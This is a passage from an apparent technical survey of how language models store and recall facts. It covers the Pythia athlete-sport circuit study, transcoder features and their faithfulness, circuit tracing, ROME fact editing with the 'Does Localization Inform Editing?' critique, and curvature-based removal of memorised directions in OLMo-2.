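This result comes from one athlete, and other neurons may partly compensate for an ablated one. The prediction also assumes that each neuron serves a limited number of facts. If a neuron's output vector is a sum of many more than 2,560 values, as in the constructions of Nichani and colleagues, the cross-talk from the other values is larger than the neuron's contribution to any one fact. The neuron's effects on Jordan's sport and team would then look unrelated even if it responded to him as a whole person. The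 low correlations are strong evidence against neurons that each recognise a few athletes, but weaker evidence against neurons that blend thousands of facts.

### Measuring an AND gate

The third test asks whether the neurons that directly affect L16H20 combine the two names themselves or receive a combination that earlier layers have already made. For this, the Google DeepMind team defined the *non-linear excess* of a neuron's activation a. For Michael Jordan, with Keith as another first name and Smith as another surname, it is

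a(Michael Jordan) − a(Keith Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) + a(Keith Smith).

If the activation is the sum of one number for the first name and one for the surname, the excess is zero. For example, if "Michael" contributes 2, "Jordan" contributes 3 and the other names contribute nothing, the excess is 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. An AND gate has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR gate, which responds to either name, has an excess of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

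A neuron with a positive excess may not have computed the AND itself, so the team compared the excess before and after the neuron's nonlinearity. The table shows this comparison for two hypothetical ReLU neurons. The first is the AND gate with a bias of −1. The second amplifies a signal for Michael Jordan that an earlier layer has already produced.

| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
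|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate, before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| AND gate, after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Amplifier, before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Amplifier, after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first neuron raises the excess from 0 to 1, so it performs the AND. The second neuron leaves the excess unchanged. Pythia uses GELU, a smoother version of ReLU, with which the first neuron would raise the excess to about 0.68 instead of 1.

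In the actual test, the team paired each of about 100 first names with each of about 100 surnames. For each athlete, they averaged over about 100 names with the same surname, 100 with the same first name and 10,000 with neither. For every neuron whose excess increased, they multiplied the increase by the neuron's direct effect on the L16H20 read-out. They then divided the sum of these products by the read-out's total non-linear excess.

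The median ratio was about 23 percent, but it should be close to 100 percent if single-step detokenisation were correct. Most of the non-linear signal that reaches L16H20 therefore comes from neurons whose input already combined the two names.

The team caution that the measure is a difference of differences of differences and that it required many subjective choices, such as treating a negative excess before the GELU as zero. None of the alternatives they tried brought the ratio close to 1. A more basic limitation is that the test does not show what the earlier layers had computed. Those layers may have produced an intermediate code for the name, or they may have already found the sport, which later neurons then amplified. In the second case, the lookup could still happen in a single step. The team nevertheless consider the simple form of the hypothesis clearly false because it failed all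 three tests.

### Scrambling the name first

Their other hypothesis was *hash and lookup*, the multi-layer code described earlier, in which early MLPs scramble each name and later ones look up the facts. The term comes from hash functions in computing, which give similar inputs unrelated, random-looking outputs. Hashing would solve the problem of overlapping keys.

The hypothesis also fits the low correlations between facts about Jordan. Once the name has its own vector, one neuron can respond to all basketball players and another to everyone who plays for a Chicago team, and the two neurons need not have anything in common except that both respond to Jordan.

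In its pure form, hashing requires no knowledge of the athletes. An MLP with random weights should do it fairly well, and should process "Michael Jordan" the same way as a name that nobody has. The Google DeepMind team did not expect this to be exactly true, because training would probably adapt the early layers to common names, but the pure form made predictions they could test.

The first prediction was that a linear probe for sport would perform no better than chance on the hashed vectors, then improve suddenly where the lookup begins. The team trained a probe after each layer on 80 percent of the two-token names and tested it on the other 20 percent, over ten random splits. Accuracy instead rose fairly smoothly across the layers. It was already about 50 percent for the plain sum of the two name vectors, against 33 percent for guessing, because some names contain tokens that hint at the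 sport. Accuracy rose most from layer 4 to layer 5, so there may be some specialisation, but no layer clearly separated hashing from lookup.

Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. To compare them, the team paired every single-token first name in their data with every single-token surname, then separated the real athletes from the invented combinations. The difference appeared even in MLP 1, which the reduced model does not need. That layer seems to help the read-out heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete, but not determine the sport. Some invented combinations were probably the names of real people, but spot checks suggested that this did not affect the result much.

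A third test supported the hypothesis. If an MLP F preserved the structure of the sum, then

F(Michael Jordan) + F(Tim Duncan) = F(Michael Duncan) + F(Tim Jordan).

The team measured the distance between the two sides and divided it by the distance they got after replacing the two swapped names with arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the MLP preserves the structure completely. A ratio of 1 means Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no closer to the real players than two random names would be.

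Most of the MLPs had ratios of 60 to 70 percent, though MLP 2's was slightly lower. Some effect is unavoidable because an MLP is non-linear, but the ratio was only 20 to 40 percent when the team randomly shuffled the weights and biases. Training therefore seems to have made the layers better at separating names that share a token. The ratio was about the same when the team started from unknown names, which suggests that the layers separate names in general, as a hash function would.

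The vectors in the residual stream lost their structure more slowly, because each layer only adds its output to what is already there. Their ratio rose from about 30 percent after layer 2 to 50 percent after layer 6, so by this measure half of the original structure remained at the end of the lookup.

The team point out that if MLPs mix whatever features they receive, interpretability researchers will find directions that stand for combinations, such as the word "the" in a mathematical text, even if the model never uses those directions.

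The evidence is broadly consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly hash but also contain some information about the sport that later layers strengthen. The team consider this version extremely hard to falsify. It does not specify how much hashing each layer does, so almost any gradual change from layer to layer would fit.

### A neuron for baseball

The easiest neuron to interpret was L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in MLP 5), which activates more strongly for baseball players than for other athletes. If we pick a baseball player and an athlete from another sport at random, it is more active for the baseball player about 89 percent of the time.

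The neuron also affects the answer. When the Google DeepMind team replaced its activity with the average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, roughly a drop in the probability of "baseball" from 85 to 75 percent. Setting the neuron to zero raised the loss to 0.559, or a probability of about 57 percent. The neuron raises the score of baseball and lowers that of football through L16H20.

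In part, the neuron amplifies signs of baseball that earlier layers have left in the residual stream, because its input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its output weights and also overlap with the direction that L16H20 reads as baseball. After the team removed these directions from the input weights, the remaining weights still ranked a baseball player above another athlete 83 percent of the time, compared with 88.7 percent before, so amplification cannot be the whole explanation.

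L5N6045 responds to a whole group of athletes, so it is not an entry in a table of athletes. It resembles the lookup neuron in the hashing hypothesis, which responds to every player of one sport. But it is only one of the roughly 50,000 neurons that Google DeepMind estimates are in the five layers, and the model still recalls the sport of most baseball players without it. It also responds to more than baseball. In news articles it was active in passages about baseball and sometimes cricket, while on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

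The team tested whether the neuron looks up individual players or only amplifies a baseball signal that the players share. From each athlete's vector, they removed the part that lay in the span of the other athletes' vectors. About 1,500 vectors span roughly 60 percent of a 2,560-dimensional space, so the remaining 40 percent should contain only information specific to that athlete. The neuron still ranked baseball players above others about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. One of the researchers initially took this as evidence that the neuron looks up individual players.

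The team later withdrew that interpretation. Suppose every baseball player's vector is the same baseball direction plus a large amount of random noise. The other players' vectors are then noisy, so no combination of them has to match the baseball direction exactly. Some of that direction survives the removal and can activate the neuron, even though the vectors contain no stored information about individuals. The result is compatible with both explanations, and the team published it mainly as a warning.

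### Early MLPs as multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues conclude that the model's early layers produce a *multi-token embedding*, a single vector for a name or other expression of several tokens. A linear map can read attributes such as the person's sport from this vector. The layers have to combine the right number of tokens, such as two for "Michael Jordan" and three for "Queen Elizabeth II". Most of this happens in the first 10 to 20 percent of the model's layers, which is consistent with the account of Geva and colleagues.

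The team suggest treating the early MLPs as a lookup table whose output is worth studying but whose internal workings may have no structure to discover. Researchers treat ordinary embedding tables this way, and don't usually try to explain why one assigns a particular vector to "cat". The team give a general argument that pure memorisation leaves little to interpret. They also trained small networks on random labels for pairs of integers and found these networks no easier to understand.

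If early layers only built such embeddings, their vectors should depend on just the last few tokens. The team tested this on general text by keeping only the zero to nine tokens before a given one and comparing the resulting vectors with those for the full text. In the earliest layers, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 but often below 0.95, and it fell gradually over the first ten layers. Punctuation marks and words such as "and" depended more on distant text. Early layers thus work mostly, but not exclusively, on nearby tokens. Removing the context made little difference for athletes' names, so the idea of an embedding fits them better than it fits general text.

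The team extrapolate their conclusion from athletes to facts about other entities. They expect it to hold when a model recognises something and recalls its attributes, but not necessarily for questions that combine several facts. They also stress that they tested a few specific hypotheses out of a very large number and cannot rule out a structure they did not think of.

The data may have been too sparse to find one. Recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes at most 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400, bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 1,200 weights would be enough, and the five MLPs have about 260 million. The team notes that 1,500 facts are few for 50,000 neurons. Nearly everything these layers store is about something else, so a neuron that looks meaningless on a list of athletes could have a clear role in other text. Many different mechanisms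 could also reproduce the same 1,500 answers.

In a comment on the study, Roger Dearnaley proposed a more direct way to see how widely a fact is distributed. Researchers could retrain MLPs 2 to 6 to change one athlete's sport while keeping all other weights as close to their old values as possible, then check which weights had changed. Nanda replied that this might not locate the original fact, because training could leave it in place and add a stronger one elsewhere that cancels it.

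The team relied entirely on individual neurons, ablations and linear probes. They trained no sparse autoencoders, since they did most of the work before these became common, and they doubted that such tools would explain how the weights perform the lookup. In a later review, Nanda still considered the circuit analysis among the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, but called the results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders. He also noted that few researchers had built on the project.

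### Related results since 2025

Later studies of other models support parts of the circuit, mainly the read-out. *Beyond Patching* and two other papers each traced factual recall through a model's layers, though none was designed to replicate the athlete study.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked the top-ranked token across the layers of Pythia 6.9B, a larger model from the same family. When the answer to a factual question was a single token, it first reached the top rank around layer 15 on average, close to L16H20's layer. The first token of a longer answer reached the top rank around layer 25. The athlete study covers the easier case, since its three sports are all single tokens.

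*Beyond Patching* (2026) traced factual recall in the much smaller Pythia 160M to one attention head in layer 11, and found a similar concentration in GPT-2 Small. By contrast, comparing numbers in Pythia 160M involved five heads and an MLP component. Models may therefore typically read out facts through a single dominant head like L16H20, but they may store those facts elsewhere.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a similar question through Google's Gemma model. The prompt first dealt with Jordan's sport and then asked for Tom Brady's. Early in the model, the vector at "Brady" already encoded the first name "Tom". Attention heads in the middle and later layers then moved "football" to the end of the prompt, and two late MLPs reinforced it. This sequence matches the one in Pythia 2.8B, but the evidence comes from a single prompt and does not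 show how the MLPs got from "Tom" and "Brady" to "football".

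## Describing recalled facts with learned sparse features

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind inspected Pythia neuron by neuron. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders instead let researchers inspect learned features, which don't have to line up with neurons. For Michael Jordan, the team expected a sparse autoencoder to find features for the first name, the surname and the sport, and perhaps one for the person if the dictionary was extremely wide. They did not expect these features to explain how the weights turn "Michael" and "Jordan" into "basketball". Because each neuron applies its nonlinearity separately, explaining that would in theory still require understanding every neuron in the layer.

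Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on the athletes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained autoencoders on Pythia 2.8B, some with 196,608 features, but no published study appears to have used either tool to examine athlete recall in Pythia, so the evidence comes from other models.

*Do I Know This Entity* (2024) found autoencoder features in Google's Gemma that respond, at the last token of a name, almost only to entities the model can recall facts about, or almost only to ones it can't. Strengthening a "known entity" feature made the model more likely to invent an answer about a made-up athlete. These features affect recall, but each one covers many entities, so it can indicate that the model has stored facts about an entity but not what those facts are.

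### A transcoder as a readable table

Transcoders offer a partial reply to the Google DeepMind team's objection, because they model the MLP's input-output map and not just a single vector. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which Nanda co-wrote, computes feature activations z(x) from the MLP's input x and adds up one output vector per active feature:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec.

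Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the activations in z(x)).

The first term penalizes differences from the MLP's output, and the second keeps most features inactive. Like a neuron, each feature has one vector that it reads and one that it writes. If a feature reads "Michael Jordan" and writes "basketball", it is an entry in a table with one neuron per fact, and we can interpret it without examining the MLP's own neurons.

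However, this table comes from the transcoder, a learned substitute for the MLP that may produce the same outputs in a different way. Researchers discuss this as the problem of *mechanistic faithfulness*.

### The graph for Michael Jordan

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how an 18-layer language model answers almost the same question that the Google DeepMind team used. They did this with a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which records how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the score of the answer.

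Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model assigned "basketball" a probability of 65 percent. The graph has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and activates features related to basketball, which raise basketball's score and lower football's. Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected basketball's score but affected the other path less.

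The name, the person and the sport all appear in the graph, as the Google DeepMind team had predicted. But the features at "Jordan" are mixed. One in layer 1 already responds to the pair "Michael Jordan", much like the AND gate described earlier. Others respond to "Michael", to other celebrities, or to both Jordan and unrelated things. One of them is more active for the word "synergy" than for Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues note that the information about Jordan seems to come from a complex set of mechanisms, as in Pythia.

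The features also leave part of the computation unexplained. With 10 million features, the largest transcoder for this model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, while using 88 features per token on average. When it replaced the MLPs completely, the model's top prediction stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. (These were all prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.)

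Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each MLP's output back as an unexplained *error node* when they trace a particular prompt. In one representative graph, 61 percent of the influence on the answer led back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, only 37 percent led back to the prompt. They do not report this figure for the Jordan graph. The method also takes the model's attention weights as given, so it cannot explain why later heads attend to the name.

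The same method revealed a much clearer lookup table for addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger Anthropic model, calculates 36 + 59, one group of features responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These features then activate others that represent sums ending in 5.

The intermediate features are necessary because a feature responds to the sum of its inputs. If a single feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The Google DeepMind team had described the same constraint for names such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It also applies to a transcoder feature that reads only the sum of two name vectors, so such a feature cannot pick out exactly the basketball players. The transcoder needs narrower intermediate features for individual people or small groups. Addition involves only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, all of them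 common, whereas there are far more people and most names are rare.

### Whether the model has the same features

A transcoder may have a "Michael Jordan" feature even if the model does not process Michael Jordan as a unit. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a simple network that returns the absolute value of each input number. The network needs two neurons per number, one for positive and one for negative values, and the transcoders normally found these. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, account for 5 percent of the data. The transcoder learned a separate feature for that input, although the network processes it like any other.

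The extra feature reduces the sparsity penalty by replacing three active features with one. Olah found that such features form when an input is repeated often enough and the pressure towards sparsity is strong enough. Famous names are also repeated inputs, so the same pressure could lead a transcoder to give them their own features. Unlike an absolute value, Jordan's sport does not follow from a general rule, so the model must have memorised it in some form. But the feature could combine the effects of thousands of neurons that have no separate entry for Jordan.

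Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this on a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. With a large enough sparsity penalty, the transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Once a feature is active, writing to later layers adds little to the penalty, so a one-step lookup table is penalized less than the real two-step calculation.

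Under the hashing hypothesis, early layers scramble a name and later layers look up the facts. A cross-layer transcoder could represent this process as a single feature that reads the name in layer 1 and writes the sport several layers later. We therefore cannot tell from the layer-1 feature in the Jordan graph whether the model looks up his sport in one step or several.

### Comparing features with neurons

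We could judge these tools better if we knew the right features in advance. For this purpose, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token, which pushes neurons to specialise. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time.

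The transcoder's error in reconstructing the MLP's output was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's. Its features also matched the neurons' output vectors more closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 between each true vector and its best-matching feature, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. Random vectors would score a little under 0.25. This supports the idea that modelling the map from input to output reveals more than modelling the output alone. But even with the right number of features and sparsity, the match was far from exact, and Korznikov and colleagues say that a model this small cannot represent world knowledge.

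They also compressed the layer into an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons and measured how its neurons related to the original ones. Each original neuron mostly corresponded to about 20 new neurons, while each new neuron mixed about 150 original ones. Storage here is distributed, but less so than in the constructions of Nichani and colleagues, where every neuron's output vector blends all the facts.

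In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how many transcoder features for pretrained models are near-copies of single neurons. They counted a feature as a match if its input and output vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, matching features made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37.1 percent in the largest. These features accounted for 57.9 to 82.8 percent of all feature activity.

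In late layers, some transcoder features thus match neurons that researchers could already study. In the early layers of two 4-billion-parameter models, however, almost no features matched neurons. Early layers are also where Pythia retrieves an athlete's sport and where the Google DeepMind team found neurons hard to interpret.

Transcoder features were also much better than neurons at detecting two-word phrases, which resemble names such as "Michael Jordan". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 phrases. For 75.6 percent of the phrases, the text that activated the chosen feature most strongly contained the phrase, but this almost never happened for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents phrases in this way.

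One reason for doubt is that features without a matching neuron capture little of how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian matrix describes this response. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Using only the neuron-like features gave the same similarity, while using only the others gave about 0.05.

A low score is weaker evidence against features for facts, because a transcoder that reproduces every stored fact perfectly could also score low. Suppose a linear memory A stores N facts, and a transcoder with one feature per fact reproduces A e_x exactly for every stored key e_x. The memory's Jacobian is A, which contains all the facts, but the transcoder's Jacobian at e_x involves only one. Their cosine similarity is about √(1 + N/d)/√N, or 0.03 for 10,000 facts and d = 1,000. Olah likewise does not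 expect a perfect match when a model uses superposition, because the neurons that carry one feature also carry others.

### When single examples take the place of features

An earlier toy model suggests why memorised facts might need their own features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to compress an input with 10,000 possible features into a hidden layer of width m = 2 and reconstruct it. Each feature was active in one of every thousand inputs on average. The network saw a fixed set of T training examples, whereas previous work on superposition had used unlimited data.

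With few examples, the network stored the examples rather than the features. The directions of the 10,000 features were scattered without order, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples formed a regular polygon, with each example taking up 2/T of a dimension. With many thousands of examples, the network represented five features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest.

Between these two extremes, neither picture was orderly, and as the dataset grew, the error on new inputs rose before it fell again. This pattern is called *double descent*. Adam Jermyn replicated the experiment in a comment published with the paper and found the same stages, although the later ones began at different dataset sizes. In his tests, networks learned general features once each feature had occurred about ten times.

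Jermyn also repeated single examples within a large dataset. One example that appeared five times among 30,000 replaced one of the model's five general features. Text from the internet resembles this dataset because it contains both general patterns and facts that recur many times.

More data does not help with pure memorisation, because no general feature would let a model work out Jordan's sport from his name. The model has to store him as a single case, however many other athletes it has seen. A layer full of such cases could look disordered to someone searching for general properties, even if it is orderly when examined person by person. The toy network is much simpler than a language model, and Henighan and colleagues expect their theory of memorisation to be too simple.

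### The size of a dictionary with one feature per entity

If the stored directions stand for individual people, the dictionary has to grow with the number of people the model stores facts about. Each feature needs 2d weights, d for the direction it reads and d for the direction it writes. In Pythia 2.8B, where d is 2,560, that is 5,120 weights per person.

Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity measurements give a rough idea of the total. Suppose a model with P parameters stores 2 bits per parameter, and the facts about each person take up b bits. The model can then store facts about at most 2P/b people. A dictionary with one feature per person would have 4dP/b weights, which is 4d/b times the size of the model. At 48 bits per person, as in their fictional biographies, Pythia could store facts about roughly 117 million people, and the dictionary would be more than 200 times larger than Pythia.

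That is an upper limit, because Pythia must also store everything else it has learned. But even if biographies took up only 1 percent of its capacity, it would store those of about 1.2 million people. The features for these people would need 6 billion weights, about twice as many as the whole model has. An associative memory is compact because facts share weights, and a dictionary that gives each person a separate feature loses this advantage.

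The dictionary also needs enough training data. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained some of their transcoders on 400 million tokens. A name that occurs once in every 100 million tokens would appear about four times in that data, fewer than the ten occurrences features needed in Jermyn's tests. A language model trained on 300 billion tokens would see the same name about 3,000 times. The model could easily have stored facts about people who hardly appear in the transcoder's training data, and those facts would end up in broader features or in the error. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of their error to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might have learned.

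Widening dictionaries has so far yielded few additional reliable features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on a layer with 10,240 neurons. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, and the researchers counted how many features appeared in both.

| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
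| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The number of shared features without a matching neuron rose from 2,200 to 11,500 as the dictionary grew about 32 times larger. Some of these features may represent phrases or people. But they came from layer 22 of 34. A model like Pythia would have looked up the name well before that point, so early layers might give a different result.

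A transcoder that covered only the 1,500 athletes could have one feature for each and still be smaller than one of Pythia's MLPs, with 7.7 million weights compared with about 52 million. It would be easy to read and could return the right output for every athlete. But it could do the same for any MLP that gives these outputs, whether that MLP uses separate entries, a sum of outer products or a code spread over several layers.

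## Splitting pretrained weight matrices into rank-one parts

Transcoders replace an MLP with new weights that are easier to interpret. Other methods keep the pretrained weights and write each matrix as a sum of outer products u v^T, as in an associative memory. Each outer product is a *rank-one* matrix, which reads its input along a single direction v and writes its output along a single direction u. Many different sums give the same matrix, so the difficulty is finding one whose parts are meaningful.

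### Changing a fact by adding one part

The idea first became popular as a way to edit facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), one of the methods that Garcia and colleagues later compared with swapping a whole MLP. ROME treats the MLP's output matrix, the B in F(x) = Bφ(x), as a linear memory. The key k for a subject is the vector φ(x) of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, so k has m entries instead of d.

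Suppose B already gives suitable outputs for the keys k_1, …, k_N, and we want it to return a new value v* for the key k*. We add a matrix D to B, which must satisfy

D k* = r, where r = v* − B k*.

Many matrices do this. ROME picks the one that changes the old outputs least, as measured by Σ_j ‖D k_j‖². Minimising this sum under the constraint, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives

D C = Λ k*^T, where C = Σ_j k_j k_j^T.

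If C has an inverse, then D = Λ (C^(−1) k*)^T. Putting this back into the constraint fixes Λ, and the result is

D = r (C^(−1) k*)^T / (k*^T C^(−1) k*).

The update that causes the smallest disturbance is therefore a single outer product. Its output direction is r, the missing part of the answer, and its input direction is C^(−1) k*, the new key turned away from directions common among the old keys.

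The earlier example with d = 2 shows how adding one fact can corrupt another. With only Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth stored, C is the identity matrix. Adding Tiger Woods and golf with the formula changes the rows of the memory from (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (−0.48, 0.36) and (0.04, −1.28). The memory then returns exactly the golf vector for Woods and still favors basketball for Jordan by a small margin. But for Ruth, golf scores 1.28 and baseball only 0.36, because Ruth's key overlaps strongly with Woods's. If C counted Ruth's key 100 times, the memory would still return baseball for Ruth but would return golf for Jordan.

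A 2 × 2 matrix can store all three facts, but ROME does not find such a matrix because its constraint requires the output to be exactly the golf vector, when golf only needs to rank first. Real MLPs have far more room for facts because their keys are longer. Each key in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, has 6,400 entries.

Meng and colleagues compute k* by averaging the neuron activations over about 50 short random contexts that end in the subject's name. They estimate C from Wikipedia text. They find v* by using gradient descent to search for an MLP output that makes the rest of the model produce the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions about what the subject is.

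"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME by inserting false statements one at a time, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one essentially every time on the original prompt and 96.4 percent of the time on rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, it still preferred that answer 75.4 percent of the time, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted every new answer but reduced this figure to 40.4 percent. Results on GPT-J were similar. The edits work in one direction only, so a model that learns a new location for the Space Needle does not learn that the location has a new landmark.

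### Why a successful edit does not locate the fact

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit with *causal tracing*. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. They then restored parts of the model's original activity to see which ones raised the probability again. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Edits to the middle layers also generalised best. Meng and colleagues took the agreement between the tracing and editing results as evidence that these MLPs store the facts.

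The agreement between tracing and editing holds only for averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing. Yet ROME raised the probability of the new answer by 99 percent of the maximum possible amount at layer 6, and by more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there, with a correlation of −0.13. In most layers the correlation was close to zero.

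Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the success of each edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing also added little when they tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. This suggests that the small gain in the first test was not only because ROME works so well almost everywhere that it leaves little variance to explain.

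Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because the residual stream is a sum. ROME searches for an output vector that leads to the new answer, and a strong enough vector can outweigh the old answer wherever that comes from, so the old fact may still be in the weights. Nanda raised the same concern about retraining Pythia's MLPs to find an athlete's sport. Hase and colleagues do not reject causal tracing, but they think it shows where the model's activations carry the information, which is a different question.

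The algebra also works for matrices that are not fact memories. D minimises the disturbance to old outputs for any B, although Meng and colleagues assume that B is the least-squares solution for the facts it stores. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to several linear maps inside Mamba, a non-transformer language model, on the grounds that any linear map can be treated as an associative memory.

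*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) strengthened the objection with a different behaviour, truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, whose 32 layers contain 1,024 attention heads. A standard method uses linear probes to pick 16 heads and then shifts their outputs, which worked much better than shifting the outputs of random heads. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the output matrices of every attention layer. Of 24 heads picked at random, five could each be edited this effectively on its own, and none of the five had stood out in the probes.

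The experiments did not test facts or MLPs, so the result does not directly show that facts can be edited anywhere. It does suggest comparing the best edit at the supposed location with the best edit elsewhere, a control that the original ROME experiments lacked.

Repeated editing causes a separate problem. Each edit adds an outer product, and the cross-talk between these products accumulates. C comes from ordinary text, so the formula doesn't specifically protect earlier edits. This may partly explain why ROME did so much damage when Garcia and colleagues used it for many edits.

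### Sorting directions by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) splits existing MLP matrices into parts and removes some of them, instead of adding a part. It sorts the parts by *curvature*, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values.

Let W be a weight matrix, a its input and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Changing W by a small matrix D changes the output by D a and the loss by about g^T D a. For a model trained with cross-entropy, the average of (g^T D a)² measures the curvature in the direction D, provided the gradients come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. If D is an outer product u v^T, this average is

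E[(g·u)² (a·v)²].

Computing the curvature for all directions at once would require a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which treats the two factors as independent:

E[(g·u)²] E[(a·v)²] = (u^T G u)(v^T A v), where G = E[g g^T] and A = E[a a^T].

Here A describes which input directions the model uses and no longer stands for the linear memory. G describes which output directions affect the loss. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, the curvature along u v^T is λμ. Taking every pair of eigenvectors splits the matrix into rank-one parts:

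W = Σ_i,j (u_i^T W v_j) u_i v_j^T.

There are as many parts as W has entries, and each has a curvature λ_i μ_j by which we can rank it.

Earlier studies had found that memorised examples have unusually high curvature, because a small change to the weights is enough to make the model forget them. Merullo and colleagues expected the directions that serve single memorised examples to have low curvature when averaged over a large amount of text. Suppose one memorised passage depends on a direction with a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for a million others. Its average curvature is about 0.0001, while a direction with a curvature of only 1 for every passage has an average of 1. Directions that serve single examples therefore end up near the bottom of the ranking, even though each has high curvature for its own example.

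They tested this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens. For memorised text, they used training passages that the model could continue word for word. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the bottom half of the directions responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorised text than to other ("clean") text, while the top tenth responded 26 percent more strongly to clean text. These differences are moderate, and both groups of directions respond to both kinds of text.

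### What the flat directions contribute

To see what the low-curvature parts do, Merullo and colleagues removed them from the two input matrices of the gated MLPs in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping the highest-curvature parts that together made up 60 percent of the total. The share of memorised training passages that the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. For famous quotations, it fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8.

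Facts suffered less than recitation, and the loss depended on whether the model had to recall the fact or could read it in the prompt:

| Test | What it requires | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recalling facts | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Relations | Recalling facts | 74.9% | 64.4% | 86% |
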